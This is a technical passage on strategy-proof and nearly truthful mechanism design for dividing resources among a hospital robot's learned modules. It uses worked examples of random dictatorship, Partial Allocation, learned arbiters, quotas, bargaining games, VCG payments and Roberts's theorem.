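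These results assume that no module is indifferent between two options. Real modules often are. For example, the delivery module may be indifferent to which corridor the robot scrubs. Gibbard notes that when a dictator's favourites tie, a second module can choose among them, and neither module gains by lying. However, *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that no version of random dictatorship for preferences with ties is both strategy-proof and efficient, meaning that no other lottery would be better for everyone.

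### What random dictatorship loses

Suppose the modules value the robot's three plans as follows.

| Plan | Module 1 (delivery) | Module 2 (scrubbing) |
|---|---|---|
| Only deliver | 1 | 0 |
| Mixed round | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only scrub | 0 | 1 |

Random dictatorship with equal odds gives each module an expected utility of 0.5. The mixed round would give each 0.9, but random dictatorship never selects it because neither module ranks it first. Random dictatorship would still not select it if both modules valued it at 0.99.

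*Efficient compromising* (Börgers and Postl, 2009) studies this problem when everybody knows that the rankings are opposed and only the values of the compromise, t₁ and t₂, are private. The compromise has the higher total utility when t₁ + t₂ is more than 1. Suppose the arbiter chooses it whenever the reported values add up to more than 1, and otherwise tosses a coin between the extremes. A module whose true value is 0.3 prefers the coin toss, which is worth 0.5 to it, so it reports 0. A module whose true value is 0.6 prefers the compromise, so it reports 1. The reports then show only which option each module prefers, not how strongly. If the true values are 0.3 and 0.9, the modules report 0 and 1, and the arbiter tosses a coin, which has a total utility of 1, when the compromise would have had 1.2.

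Choosing between the extremes in some other way does not fix this. Börgers and Postl proved that, when the two values are independent and can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, no rule can always make the efficient choice and keep reports honest, even if honesty only has to be best on average against an honest partner. In their account, probability takes the place of money. A module gets a higher chance of compromise by accepting a lower chance of its favourite, but it cannot give up more probability than it has. Their calculations suggest that the best feasible rules lose surprisingly little efficiency.

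Under one simple rule, the arbiter asks each module whether it accepts the mixed round, chooses that round if both accept, and tosses a coin otherwise. Whatever the other module does, each module does best to accept if its value for the mixed round is above 0.5 and refuse otherwise. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this rule improves on a coin toss by three quarters as much as an arbiter with perfect information could.

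Hylland's theorem does not rule this out, because it applies to modules that might have any ranking. Börgers and Smith study a similar rule for that case. Each module submits a ranking and a set of acceptable options. If the sets overlap, the arbiter runs random dictatorship within the overlap. Otherwise, it runs ordinary random dictatorship.

Suppose module 1 values the mixed round at 0.8. If module 2 ranks scrubbing first but also accepts the mixed round, accepting it too raises module 1's expected utility from 0.5 to 0.8. But if module 2 ranks the mixed round first and accepts no other plan, accepting it lowers module 1's expected utility from 0.9 to 0.8. So module 1's best report depends on what module 2 reports.

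Börgers and Smith proved that this rule has an equilibrium in which every participant expects to do at least as well as under random dictatorship, whatever it believes about the others, and some expect to do better. No rule can guarantee such an improvement when the results are judged after the true preferences are known. Training rewards a module for its average result against the partners it meets, so the guarantee about expectations matters more here, at least until someone replaces one of those partners.

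### Dividing two resources

When the robot divides its day and night hours, each module prefers more hours to fewer. This rules out most conceivable preferences, but not enough of them to allow a better rule. Lin Zhou proved in 1991 that when two parties divide two or more goods and may have any preferences that favour larger and more balanced bundles, every strategy-proof and efficient rule always gives everything to the same party. *Strategy-proof Allocation for Restricted Economic Domains* (Schummer, 1997) proves the same for linear preferences, which the hospital robot's modules have.

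Modules 1 and 2 report values r₁ and r₂ for the day hours, and 1 − r₁ and 1 − r₂ for the night hours. If r₁ is greater than r₂, the efficient divisions form a path along which module 1 gains all the day hours before it gains any night hours. Whatever their exact values, module 1 prefers divisions further along this path and module 2 prefers divisions closer to its start. If a module could move the division along the path by changing its report, it would choose the report that moved the division in its favor. A strategy-proof rule must therefore pick the same division, p, for all reports with r₁ above r₂. By the same reasoning, it must pick one division, q, for all reports with r₁ below r₂, where module 1 gains the night hours first.

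Suppose both modules have the same true value, r. Each could obtain p or q by reporting a value slightly above or below r, so each must like what it gets by reporting truthfully at least as much as p or q. Because their values are identical, whatever one module gains the other loses, so both must be indifferent between p and q. This has to hold for every r, so p and q must be the same division. The two paths meet only where module 1 gets nothing or everything.

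Under one natural rule, the arbiter gives the day hours to the module that reports the higher value for them, and the night hours to the other. This is efficient if the reports are true, but a module can gain by exaggerating. Suppose modules 1 and 2 truly value the day hours at 0.6 and 0.7. If both report truthfully, module 1 gets the night hours, which it values at 0.4. If it reports 0.8 instead, it gets the day hours, which it values at 0.6.

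Schummer notes that four possible linear preferences are enough for the theorem to hold, but three are not. For example, suppose a module's value for the day can only be 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. The arbiter starts by assigning the day hours to module 1 and the night hours to module 2, and swaps them if r₁ is below r₂. Neither module loses by the swap, and the rule is efficient and strategy-proof.

Allowing only three reports would not have the same effect if the true values varied more. Modules with true values of 0.6 and 0.9 would both report 2/3 and get utilities of 0.6 and 0.1. Giving module 1 all the night hours and a third of the day hours instead would keep its utility at 0.6 and raise module 2's to 0.6.

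The problem disappears with only one resource, because an even split of the battery charge is efficient and no report can change it. For more than two parties, Schummer describes fixed-price trading rules that are strategy-proof but not efficient. Tolerating small gains from lying does not help much either, since Schummer (1999), in *Almost-dominant Strategy Implementation*, found that one party still gets nearly all of one good.

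### The premises inside a machine

If the designer can compute each module's preferences, as Ecoffet and Lehman propose, the arbiter does not rely on reports, so the theorems of Gibbard, Hylland, Zhou and Schummer about misreporting no longer matter. Arrow's theorem still applies because it already assumes honest rankings. A common scale lets the arbiter add up utilities and so avoid Arrow's theorem, but a module that reports its own utilities can still exaggerate them. To avoid both problems, the designer needs accurate utilities and a common scale.

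Although the designer writes the reward functions, a module can have different preferences on different nights, because its ranking of the plans also depends on the orders, the dirt and the battery. The same delivery module may rank the mixed round first on a quiet evening and last on a busy one. The preferences that matter for the theorems are those the arbiter cannot rule out from what it observes for itself. An arbiter that sees the order book can rule out more of them, but Schummer's result shows that even a little remaining uncertainty can be enough for an impossibility result.

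For modules that train together and adapt to each other's habits, a designer might also replace strategy-proofness with the weaker requirement that every Nash equilibrium of the reporting game lead to the outcome the designer wants. Laffont and Maskin (1982) explain in *Nash and Dominant Strategy Implementation in Economic Environments* that this often gains nothing. If the rule must pick a single outcome and the set of possible preferences is rich enough, any rule that a designer can achieve through Nash equilibrium is also strategy-proof.

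The set of all rankings is rich in their sense, but the set of linear preferences over hours is not, because a rich set must include nonlinear blends of two preferences. Equilibrium can therefore achieve more when modules divide hours than when they choose among arbitrary plans. This fits the earlier finding that two modules can reach an efficient division even when both misreport, but the designer has to rely on training to find the equilibrium.

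The ban on payments is the easiest premise to drop because a designer can subtract any amount from a module's reward, whereas spouses, as Börgers and Postl remark, seldom pay each other to settle where to have dinner. Subtracting from rewards makes other strategy-proof rules possible.

### Two options

A majority vote between two fixed options is strategy-proof, because a module that votes for the option it ranks lower can only help that option win. The vote ignores how strongly each module prefers one option to the other.

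This protection does not carry over to a series of votes. Suppose the robot has a third module that looks after the battery, and the rankings are:

| Module | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (delivery) | Deliver | Mixed | Scrub |
| 2 (scrubbing) | Mixed | Scrub | Deliver |
| 3 (battery) | Scrub | Deliver | Mixed |

The arbiter first holds a vote between delivering and the mixed round, and then between the winner and scrubbing. If all modules vote honestly, delivering wins the first vote and loses the second, so module 1 gets scrubbing, its last choice. If module 1 instead votes for the mixed round in the first vote, the mixed round wins both votes.

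Each round had only two options, but the procedure as a whole had three possible outcomes, so the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applied. Similarly, when modules vote at every step of an episode, a module may gain by voting against its immediate preference to change which choices come later, even if each choice is only between left and right.

### Options on a line

Preferences are single-peaked when the options lie on a line, each module has one best point, and options on either side get worse the further they are from it. The robot's speed might be an example. Suppose the delivery module's best speed is 1.5 metres per second, the battery module's is 0.8 and the scrubbing module's is 0.4.

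If the arbiter averaged the three reports, the robot would travel at 0.9, and the delivery module could get its preferred 1.5 by reporting 3.3. The median, the middle of the three reports, is 0.8. The delivery module cannot raise it, because any report above 0.8 leaves the median unchanged and any report below 0.8 lowers it. Similarly, the scrubbing module wants a lower speed but cannot lower the median. The battery module already has its preferred speed. So none of the three can gain by misreporting, and the same reasoning works for any other set of reports.

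In 1980 Hervé Moulin described all the strategy-proof rules for single-peaked preferences, which Schummer cites as a generalisation of the median. One version takes the median of the reports together with fixed numbers chosen by the designer. With only the delivery and scrubbing modules reporting, the designer could include 1.0, and the median of 0.4, 1.0 and 1.5 would be 1.0. Random dictatorship would send the robot out at 0.4 or 1.5, depending on the draw.

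The median does not account for how much each module loses by moving away from its best speed, and it resists misreporting only when each module's preferences have a single peak. Suppose scrubbing works best at 0.4, nearly as well in two quick passes at 1.5, and badly in between. By reporting 1.5, the scrubbing module moves the median from 0.8 to 1.5, which works better for it.

Misreporting is also harder to prevent when the options don't lie on a line, as would happen if the arbiter had to choose speed and brush pressure together. Zhou studied several settings in which all parties share the same outcome, including one where each party has a best point. Schummer reports that in those settings, every strategy-proof rule whose outcomes vary in at least two dimensions is dictatorial.

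### Objectives restricted in advance

The accept-or-toss rule and the three-value swap rule both worked because the designer had ruled out some preferences beforehand. The accept-or-toss rule needed the modules' rankings to be opposed, and the swap rule needed their values to come from a short list. A designer can sometimes guarantee these conditions through the reward functions, but has to check that they hold in every situation the robot might encounter.

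Restricting how strongly modules prefer one option to another, but not how they rank the options, achieves less. Lederer (2025) studies lottery rules that must be strategy-proof only for a set of utility functions specified in advance. If that set meets mild symmetry conditions, no such rule can always choose the option that beats every other in a majority vote whenever one exists. If voters are close to indifferent between their two favourites, no efficient rule of this kind can be much more decisive than random dictatorship with equal odds. The hospital robot's modules meet this last condition if they value the mixed round almost as highly as their favourite plan, which is also when they would lose least by compromising.

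## Truthful and nearly truthful arbitration without payments

The impossibility theorems rule out an arbiter that is strategy-proof and fully efficient and also gives every module some influence. A designer who can accept some inefficiency, or only approximate truthfulness, has more options.

### Keeping part of the bargain

The Partial Allocation mechanism of Cole and colleagues starts from the Nash solution and withholds part of what each module won. The arbiter works in three steps:

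1. Compute the Nash solution from the reports.
2. For each module, compute the Nash solution that the others would reach without it.
3. Let each module keep a fraction f of everything it won in step 1. With equal weights, f is the product of the other modules' reported utilities in step 1, divided by the same product in step 2.

So a module keeps less of its bundle the more its presence lowers the others' utilities. With two modules, removing one in step 2 leaves the other with everything and a utility of 1. Each module therefore keeps a fraction of its bundle equal to the other's utility under the Nash solution. *Truthfulness, Proportional Fairness, and Efficiency* (Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel, 2018) includes this short form.

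In the hospital robot, the Nash solution gives each module its favourite resource, worth 0.75. Each module then keeps three quarters of that resource, or nine hours out of twelve, for a utility of 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. If module 1 instead reports 0.3 and 0.7, the misreport that raised its Nash utility to 0.82 and lowered module 2's to 0.54, it keeps only 54 per cent of its larger bundle, for a utility of 0.44.

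No other misreport helps module 1 either. Module 1 ends up with the true utility of its bundle multiplied by module 2's reported utility. If module 1 reports truthfully, the Nash solution is by definition the division that maximizes this product, so a false report can only leave the product the same or reduce it. The same argument holds for more than two modules, because a module's own report does not affect the denominator of its fraction.

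With equal weights, two modules each keep at least half of their Nash utility, and three each keep at least four ninths. As the number of modules grows, the guarantee falls towards 1/e, about 37 per cent. The worst case is a single shared resource. If two modules divide a battery charge, each is allocated half and keeps half of that, so half the charge goes unused. An even split would be just as strategy-proof and waste nothing. The mechanism does best when the modules value different resources. If each valued its favourite resource at 0.95, each would keep 95 per cent of it.

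Cole and colleagues also proved that no strategy-proof rule can guarantee each of n modules more than (n + 1)/2n of its Nash utility. This bound is three quarters for two modules and approaches one half as n grows. In the proof, each module places a high value on one resource of its own and a low value on many others. If a module pretended to value everything equally, a rule with a good guarantee would have to give it a large share of the lesser resources. A strategy-proof rule must therefore give each truthful module at least as much utility as it would gain from this pretence, but there are not enough resources to do that for all of them.

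### Two resources

That bound holds only when there are many resources. For two resources, Cole and colleagues describe a strategy-proof rule that guarantees two modules at least two thirds of their Nash utility, and a more complex one that guarantees 83 per cent. The simpler rule never gives a module parts of both resources. The Nash solution in the running example already has this form, so each module gets its full 0.75 and the rule wastes no hours.

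The rule changes the outcome when the Nash solution would split a resource. Suppose modules 1 and 2 value the day hours at 0.6 and 0.7, the case in which giving the day to the higher report rewarded exaggeration. The Nash solution gives module 2 five sixths of the day, worth 0.58, and gives module 1 the rest of the day and the whole night, worth 0.5. Under the simpler rule, module 1 gets either the whole night, worth 0.4, or half the day, worth 0.3, whichever is better according to its report. The night is worth 80 per cent of module 1's Nash utility, so the arbiter cuts module 2's share to 80 per cent of its Nash share. Module 2 gets two thirds of the day, worth 0.47, and the last third goes unused. If module 1 claims to value the day at 0.8, it gets half the day, which is worth only 0.3 to it. Under Partial Allocation, honest modules would get just 0.29 each.

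When many modules compete for few resources, the losses can be much smaller. For that case, Cole and colleagues give another strategy-proof rule, which raises prices until each module can spend its whole budget on one resource. If every resource's price in the Nash solution is at least ten times a module's budget, each module gets at least ten elevenths of its Nash utility. A robot with two or three modules falls far short of that condition.

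### What withholding requires

Partial Allocation assumes that a module cares only about its own bundle. This assumption fails if the delivery trolley leaves tracks on the clean floor. The arbiter also must know how much utility a module loses when it gives up part of its bundle. If utility is the square root of the share, a module that should keep half of its utility must keep a quarter of its bundle. So the mechanism can handle diminishing returns when the designer knows their shape, but not when the modules misreport that shape, as in the battery example.

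Small errors in the calculation create little incentive to misreport. If the arbiter's search always reaches at least 99 per cent of the best possible product, Cole and colleagues' bound limits the gain from a misreport to about 2 per cent.

The idle hours are harder to accept. In the running example the robot stands still for six hours out of twenty-four, and both modules would do better if the robot used them. But if the arbiter gave those hours back, the result would be the ordinary Nash solution, and modules could again gain by misreporting. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1992), in *Multidimensional Bargains and the Desirability of Ex Post Inefficiency*, found the same problem in bargains over several goods where one party has private information. When the ideal division would reward a false report, the best arrangement that keeps the party honest generally includes some divisions that both sides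 would want to change afterwards. The least wasteful deterrent is to distort the division that follows a tempting report in a way that hurts a liar more than an honest party. This deterrent fails if the parties expect to renegotiate.

People find it hard to rule out a renegotiation that would benefit everyone. An arbiter with a fixed rule can do it more easily, provided the designer doesn't change the rule. The robot can also spend the idle hours on something neither module values, such as installing updates.

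### Learned rules that waste less

A designer who tolerates small gains from misreporting can avoid most of the waste. In *Learning Payment-Free Resource Allocation Mechanisms*, Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network called ExS-Net as the arbiter. The network divides each resource among the participants and one artificial participant, whose share it discards. Training raises the product of utilities while keeping low the average amount a participant could gain by lying when the others are honest.

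They tested it on random problems with two participants and two resources:

| Rule | Product of utilities | Average gain from lying | Resources used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash solution | 0.080 | 0.0037 | 57% |
| Partial Allocation | 0.022 | 0 | 26% |
| ExS-Net | 0.072 | 0.0004 | 55% |
| ExS-Net trained on strategic reports | 0.070 | 0.0005 | 55% |

Even the Nash solution left 43 per cent of the resources unused, because participants often wanted little or none of a resource. ExS-Net used almost as much and removed about nine tenths of the gain from lying, but it lowered the product by a tenth. For the last row, the training data came from participants who had already learned to exploit the Nash solution, and the results barely changed. This is encouraging for a designer whose only records come from modules that were misreporting. In larger tests with 40 to 60 participants, the gain from lying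 fell by 88 to 96 per cent, and participants kept more than 82 per cent of their Nash utility on average.

A later network, RPF-Net, builds the Nash calculation into the arbiter and adds a learned correction that steers it away from the divisions most open to exploitation. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *Regularized Proportional Fairness Mechanism for Resource Allocation Without Money*, found that RPF-Net clearly outperformed ExS-Net. They also developed a method for computing how much a participant can gain by lying under the Nash solution, which is 17 per cent in their two-resource example. A designer could use this method to decide whether the problem is worth fixing.

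Both networks limit the average gain from misreporting, but the gain can still be large in rare situations. A module in training is well suited to finding these situations, since it will repeat any report that happened to benefit it. The tests also assume that all other participants are honest, so they don't show what happens when several modules learn to exploit the network together.

### Caps that depend on the other module

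Some modules need a certain amount of a resource and have no use for more. *Resource Allocation in the Brain* (Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, 2014) studies this case in a model of three brain systems, each responsible for one task. A coordinator divides a fixed supply of resources among them. A system performs perfectly if it gets what it needs, and worse the further it falls short. The coordinator knows that the first system alone could use the whole supply. It doesn't know what the other two need, only how likely each level of need is. It seeks the strategy-proof rule with the highest expected total performance.

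The best such rule gives each of these two systems what it requests, up to a cap that depends only on the other system's request. A system therefore gains nothing by overstating its needs. If it needs less than its cap, an honest request already gets it everything it needs, and if it needs more, it can't get more than the cap however much it requests.

Suppose the hospital robot also patrols the building, and patrols could fill all twenty-four hours. For this example, day and night hours are equally useful. Deliveries and scrubbing each need between 0 and 15 hours, with every amount equally likely, and each of the three jobs suffers a loss equal to the square of its missing hours. The formula that Alonso and colleagues derive for this case gives deliveries a cap of

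5 − ⅔ × (hours that scrubbing requests)

if scrubbing requests less than 3 hours, and a cap of 3 hours otherwise. The same formula applies to scrubbing with the roles exchanged, and patrols get the rest. If scrubbing requests 1.5 hours, for example, deliveries can have up to 4. A delivery module that needs 10 hours gets 4 whether it requests 10 or 15.

The cap falls as the other module requests more because each hour of scrubbing leaves less time for patrols, so taking another hour from them does more harm. It falls by less than an hour for each hour requested because part of that hour comes from patrols. It stops falling at 3 because scrubbing has reached its own cap.

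To keep reports truthful, the rule gives easy jobs too much time and hard jobs too little. If deliveries and scrubbing need 3 hours each, both get all 3, although a fully informed arbiter would give each 1 hour and leave more for patrols. If they need 12 hours each, they still get 3, although a fully informed arbiter would give each 4. Alonso and colleagues calculate that in an example with these proportions, total performance is about 20 per cent worse than with full information. Simpler rules that put one system first do about 60 per cent worse.

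The coordinator can also work without requests. It can supply each module with a resource at a steady rate, watch for one to stop consuming, and redirect what that module would have received. A module then needs to know only whether more of the resource would be useful. Alonso and colleagues argue that brains could plausibly work this way. Their evidence is that the model fits known patterns in experiments on people, and they did not test it on artificial modules.

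The rule depends on each module reaching a point where more hours no longer help it. The modules in the running example always gain from another hour, so each would request the maximum and the caps would turn into fixed allotments. Even a module that does reach such a point may misreport. A delivery module that needs 1 hour loses nothing by requesting 3, but this lowers the scrubbing module's cap from 4.3 hours to 3. Alonso and colleagues assume that an indifferent system makes the request that suits the coordinator. Training gives a module no reason to do so unless unneeded hours carry a small penalty. Alonso and colleagues report similar results for a version in which excess resources reduce performance.

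The coordinator may also have to learn how much each system tends to need. In the model, it discovers each system's true need after every round and raises the cap of a system that has recently needed a lot. When the hard task changes, the wrong system keeps getting resources for a while. Alonso and colleagues connect this delay with people's slowness after switching tasks. This learning is safe from manipulation only if the coordinator observes the needs directly. If it inferred them from requests, a module could overstate its current need to get a higher cap in later rounds.

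Another option is to merge the two modules into one that pursues both objectives. The merged module divides its hours well between deliveries and scrubbing, but it ignores what those hours are worth to patrols. Alonso and colleagues find that merging is better than keeping the modules separate when deliveries and scrubbing matter little compared with patrols, and worse when they matter a lot.

### Linking decisions

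An arbiter that makes the same kind of decision many times can limit how often a module claims urgency. Suppose the robot must spend each shift either delivering or scrubbing. Winning a shift is worth 2 to a module if the shift is urgent for it and 1 if it is routine. Each shift has a 50% chance of being urgent for each module, independently across shifts and modules.

If the arbiter decides each shift separately and favours urgent jobs, both modules will always claim urgency. The arbiter then has to toss a coin every time, which gives each module an average of 0.75 per shift. If the arbiter knew the true stakes and tossed a coin only when they were equal, each module would average 0.875.

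The arbiter can instead decide two shifts together and require each module to mark exactly one as urgent. If only one module marks a shift, that module wins it, and a coin toss settles ties. Marking a shift raises a module's chance of winning it from zero to one half if the rival has marked the same shift, and from one half to one if not. Either way, the mark adds half the shift's stake to the module's expected payoff, so each module does best to mark the shift with the higher stake. For example, if the delivery module's stakes are 2 and 1 and the rival is equally likely to mark either shift, marking the first gives the delivery module 1.75 on average and marking the second gives it 1.25.

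The quota sometimes forces a false report, because a module may have two urgent shifts or none. Averaged over all cases, each module gets 0.81 per shift, which is half of the possible improvement. Forced errors become rarer when the arbiter links more shifts:

| Shifts decided together | Marks per module | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 2 | 63% |
| 20 | 10 | 82% |
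| 100 | 50 | 92% |

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, proved a general version. Their mechanism applies a rule to many independent copies of the same decision and requires each participant's reports to match the known frequency of its preferences. The rule can be any that is efficient on average, before anyone knows the stakes. In one equilibrium, everyone lies as little as the quota allows, and the share of decisions that differ from the target shrinks towards zero as the number of copies grows. Every other equilibrium also gives the participants close to their target utilities. A participant that is as truthful as possible gets roughly its target utility whatever the others do, which helps when a partner may still be learning.

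The result depends on the target rule being efficient. Under a quota, a module can only rearrange its reports among the shifts. If swapping an urgent report with a routine one helped a module on average, a rule with the swap built in would be better for that module and no worse for the others, so the target rule would not be efficient.

*Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) "Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions"* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects one of the bounds in the argument, but the share of lies still goes to zero as the number of linked decisions grows. With a finite number of decisions, some loss always remains, as *Inefficiencies on Linking Decisions* shows for voting. For two parties who bargain over many identical trades at once, *A note on linked bargaining* describes a mechanism with richer reports whose loss shrinks exponentially with the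 number of trades.

A quota resembles a voting budget, except that the designer also fixes how many reports of each size a module must send, and so has to know the right numbers. Suppose orders fall and only a fifth of shifts are urgent for deliveries, but the quota still requires the delivery module to mark half of them as urgent. Over many shifts, three in five of its marks go to routine work. The delivery module gets 0.65 per shift, compared with 0.5 under a corrected quota, while scrubbing gets 0.88 instead of 1.1.

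The arbiter can't detect this from the marks, because they match the quota whatever the true frequency is. Asking the modules wouldn't help either, because every extra mark benefits its owner. Each module would claim that all its shifts are urgent, and the arbiter would be back to tossing coins. The arbiter has to get the frequency from something the modules don't control, such as the order book.

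A quota that matches the long-run frequency of urgent shifts can also fail if those shifts come in runs. During a flu outbreak, nearly every shift in a month may be urgent for deliveries, and a monthly quota would make the module report half of them as routine. A yearly quota would fit better, but the module would have to decide how many marks to save. Jackson and Sonnenschein avoid this problem by letting participants see all their stakes before they report. With only two levels of urgency, a module can mark urgent shifts until its marks run out, but with more levels it has to guess whether a more urgent shift is coming.

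### Reaching the bargain in equilibrium

Modules that train together may learn each other's utilities even though the arbiter doesn't know them. Two games from the economics literature use that knowledge. In both, the modules make offers and choices instead of reporting utilities, and the arbiter only enforces the rules.

Hervé Moulin's 1984 game leads to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Each module bids a probability, and the higher bidder proposes a division. If the other module rejects the proposal, it may choose any division with a probability equal to the winning bid, and with the remaining probability the robot stays parked.

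In the running example, a module that can choose freely gets 1, so rejecting an offer is worth exactly the winning bid. A module that wins with a bid of 0.6 must offer its rival 0.6 and can keep 0.8, so the rival would have done better by outbidding it. A module that wins with 0.9 must offer 0.9 and keeps only 0.3, so it would have done better by losing. Winning and losing are equally good only at a bid of 0.75, where both modules get 0.75, which is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

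J. V. Howard's 1992 game leads to the Nash solution. Module 1 proposes a division y, and module 2 answers with a division x and a probability p. The robot then stays parked with probability 1 − p. Otherwise, module 1 chooses between x and a lottery that gives y with probability p and leaves the robot parked with probability 1 − p.

Module 1 will choose x as long as u₁(x) is at least p × u₁(y). Module 2 wants p to be as high as possible, so it sets p = u₁(x)/u₁(y), provided that this is no more than 1. Its own expected utility is then

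p × u₂(x) = u₁(x)u₂(x)/u₁(y),

which is largest when x is the Nash solution. Module 2 maximises the product of utilities although it cares only about its own. If module 1 greedily names the division that gives it everything, p is 0.75 and module 1 expects 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. If it names a division worth only 0.6 to it, module 2 holds it to 0.6. It does best by naming the Nash solution, in which case p is 1 and both modules get 0.75 for certain.

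Neither game wastes anything in equilibrium, and Laffont and Maskin's result that Nash equilibrium often achieves no more than strategy-proofness does not apply to them. The predictions assume more than a Nash equilibrium because they also require each module to respond well to offers that should not occur in equilibrium. Modules in training see few such offers once play has settled, so they may never learn good responses to them.

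A module that has stopped learning can also exploit these games. Suppose it always rejects any proposal worth less than 0.9 to it, even when the winning bid is 0.75. Its rival gets nothing from a rejection, since the robot then either stays parked or follows the rejecting module's favourite plan. The rival therefore does best to offer 0.9 and keep 0.3.

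## Payments taken from a module's reward

Most of the impossibility theorems assume that a report can change only what the robot does. A designer can give it a second effect by charging for it. After the arbiter has chosen a plan a, the training code subtracts a payment pᵢ from module i's reward, so that the module learns from

vᵢ(a) − pᵢ,

where vᵢ(a) is the plan's true value to the module and the payment depends on the reports. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, propose this for learning agents that share an environment: at every step, each agent's utility is its reward minus a payment.

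The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem assumes that participants might rank the possible outcomes in any order. With payments, an outcome is a plan together with a list of charges, and some rankings are impossible because each module prefers a lower charge for itself and treats a one-point charge as cancelling exactly one point of value. *Mechanism Design* gives this restriction as the reason the theorem no longer applies. Economists have to assume that people treat money this way, but modules do so by construction because the training code subtracts the charge from their reward.

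### Second-price auctions and the VCG rule

Suppose the hospital robot's two modules compete for the next hour, which is worth 8 to deliveries and 5 to scrubbing. If the winner paid its own bid, the delivery module would do best to bid just over 5, since winning with a bid of 8 would leave it with nothing. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder still wins but pays the second-highest bid. The delivery module then pays 5 and keeps 3, whether it bids 6, 8 or 80. A module's bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays, so by bidding honestly it wins exactly when the hour is worth more to it than the price. If the scrubbing module bid 9 to win, it would pay 8 for an hour worth 5 to it and lose 3.

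The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, or VCG, extends this to any choice among plans:

1. Choose the plan with the highest total reported value.
2. For each module, find the plan that would have won without it.
3. Charge the module the difference between what the others would have had under that plan and what they have now, going by their own reports.

Take three modules and a robot at a junction.

| | Module A | Module B | Module C |
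|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Go right | 0 | 6 | 6 |

In this example, left is worth 10 to module A, and right is worth 6 each to modules B and C, so right wins by 12 to 10. Without B, left would have won by 10 to 6, and A and C together would have received 10. They now receive 6, so B pays the difference of 4. C also pays 4 by the same calculation, which leaves B and C with 2 each. A pays nothing because its report did not change the outcome.

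If A reports that left is worth 13, left wins. The other two modules get nothing, but they would have had 12 without A, so A loses 12 from its reward. Left is worth only 10 to A, so A ends up 2 worse off than if it had reported truthfully.

The general proof is short. Under step 3, a module's payoff is its own true value for the chosen plan, plus the other modules' reported values for it, minus an amount that its own report cannot change. The arbiter chooses the plan with the highest total reported value. If the module reports honestly, that plan also gives it the highest payoff.

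The payments guarantee that a module never does worse by reporting honestly than by lying, but some lies earn just as much. When A and C are honest, B keeps 2 for any report above 4, so training does not favor the honest report of 6 over the others in that range. The honest report earns more than those alternatives only if the other modules' reports vary between decisions.

This slack can let two modules drift into inflated reports that produce the wrong choice. Suppose going right is worth only 1 each to B and C, but both have come to report 11. Right wins by 22 to 10. Neither pays anything, because right would have won by 11 to 10 without either of them. Neither has a reason to change its report, and A would have to pay 22 to win. If C had reported 1, B would have had to report more than 9 for right to win, and would have paid 9. A designer can reduce the risk by varying the rivals during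 training, so that modules sometimes have to pay when they inflate their reports.

### The hospital timetable

VCG amounts to two second-price auctions here, one for the twelve day hours and one for the twelve night hours. Module 1 values the day hours at 0.75 and module 2 values them at 0.25, so module 1 wins them and pays 0.25. Module 2 wins the night hours on the same terms. If module 1 quadruples its reported values, it wins all twenty-four hours, as it did under the weighted sum, but it now pays 0.25 for the day and 0.75 for the night. That leaves it with 0, compared with 0.5 if it reports honestly.

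Unlike Partial Allocation, VCG leaves no hours idle. The deterrent costs no deliveries and no clean floors, only points in a training log.

The designer has little freedom in setting the charges. *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods* (Laffont and Green, 1977) proved that the only strategy-proof rules that always choose efficiently are those Theodore Groves had proposed. These rules charge as VCG does and may add any amount that the module's own report does not affect. The proof assumed a very wide range of possible preferences. *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains* (Holmström, 1979) showed that the result still holds whenever the possible valuations form a convex set, meaning that every blend of two possible valuations is also possible. Additive linear valuations form such a set, so any other charges for the timetable would either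 let a module gain by lying or give up the highest total.

### Roberts's theorem

VCG makes one particular rule strategy-proof, the one that maximises the total. A designer might hope to find charges that do the same for the Nash solution. Kevin Roberts's theorem of 1979 largely rules this out. As Mishra and Sen (2010), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, state it, a strategy-proof rule with payments must choose the plan that maximises

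λ₁v₁(a) + λ₂v₂(a) + … + λₙvₙ(a) + b(a),

where the weights λ are fixed and never negative, at least one of them is positive, and b(a) is a fixed bonus or handicap for each plan. At the junction, for example, a bonus of 3 for going left would make left win by 13 to 12. If only one module has a positive weight, that module is a dictator who chooses at fixed prices.

The theorem assumes that there are at least three plans, that each plan wins for some reports, that the rule uses no lotteries, and that a module's utility is its value for the chosen plan minus its payment. It also assumes that a module's value for each plan could be any number, positive or negative, whatever its values for the others.

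Once module 2's report is fixed, module 1's report must not change the price module 1 pays for any given plan. Otherwise, module 1 would send whichever report got it the same plan for less. To see what goes wrong with the Nash product, suppose the disagreement point is zero and module 2 values plan X at 0.2 and plan Y at 0.4.

| Module 1's values (X, Y) | Product for X | Product for Y | Nash choice |
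|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.08 | X |
| 0.9, 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.20 | Y |

In the first row, module 1 prefers X by 0.3 and should get it, so the payment for X can be at most 0.3 more than the payment for Y. In the second row, it prefers X by 0.4 but should get Y, so the payment for X must be at least 0.4 more. No payments can meet both conditions, because payments act on differences between values, while the Nash product depends on their ratios.

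Roberts's assumption of unlimited values does not fit the Nash product well, because gains over disagreement should be positive. Mishra and Sen proved a result that does not need this assumption. If each module's values can lie anywhere in an open interval, such as between 0 and 1, and the rule treats all plans alike, then the rule must be a weighted sum without bonuses. The Nash product with a fixed disagreement point treats all plans alike but is not a weighted sum, so this result rules it out too.

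Mishra and Sen repeat an example of a strategy-proof rule that does not have Roberts's form. The example has two participants, three options and values between 0 and 1, and the rule does not treat the options alike. Mishra and Sen also point out that their result does not cover auctions, because a bidder who cares only about its own goods assigns a value of zero to every outcome in which it receives none.

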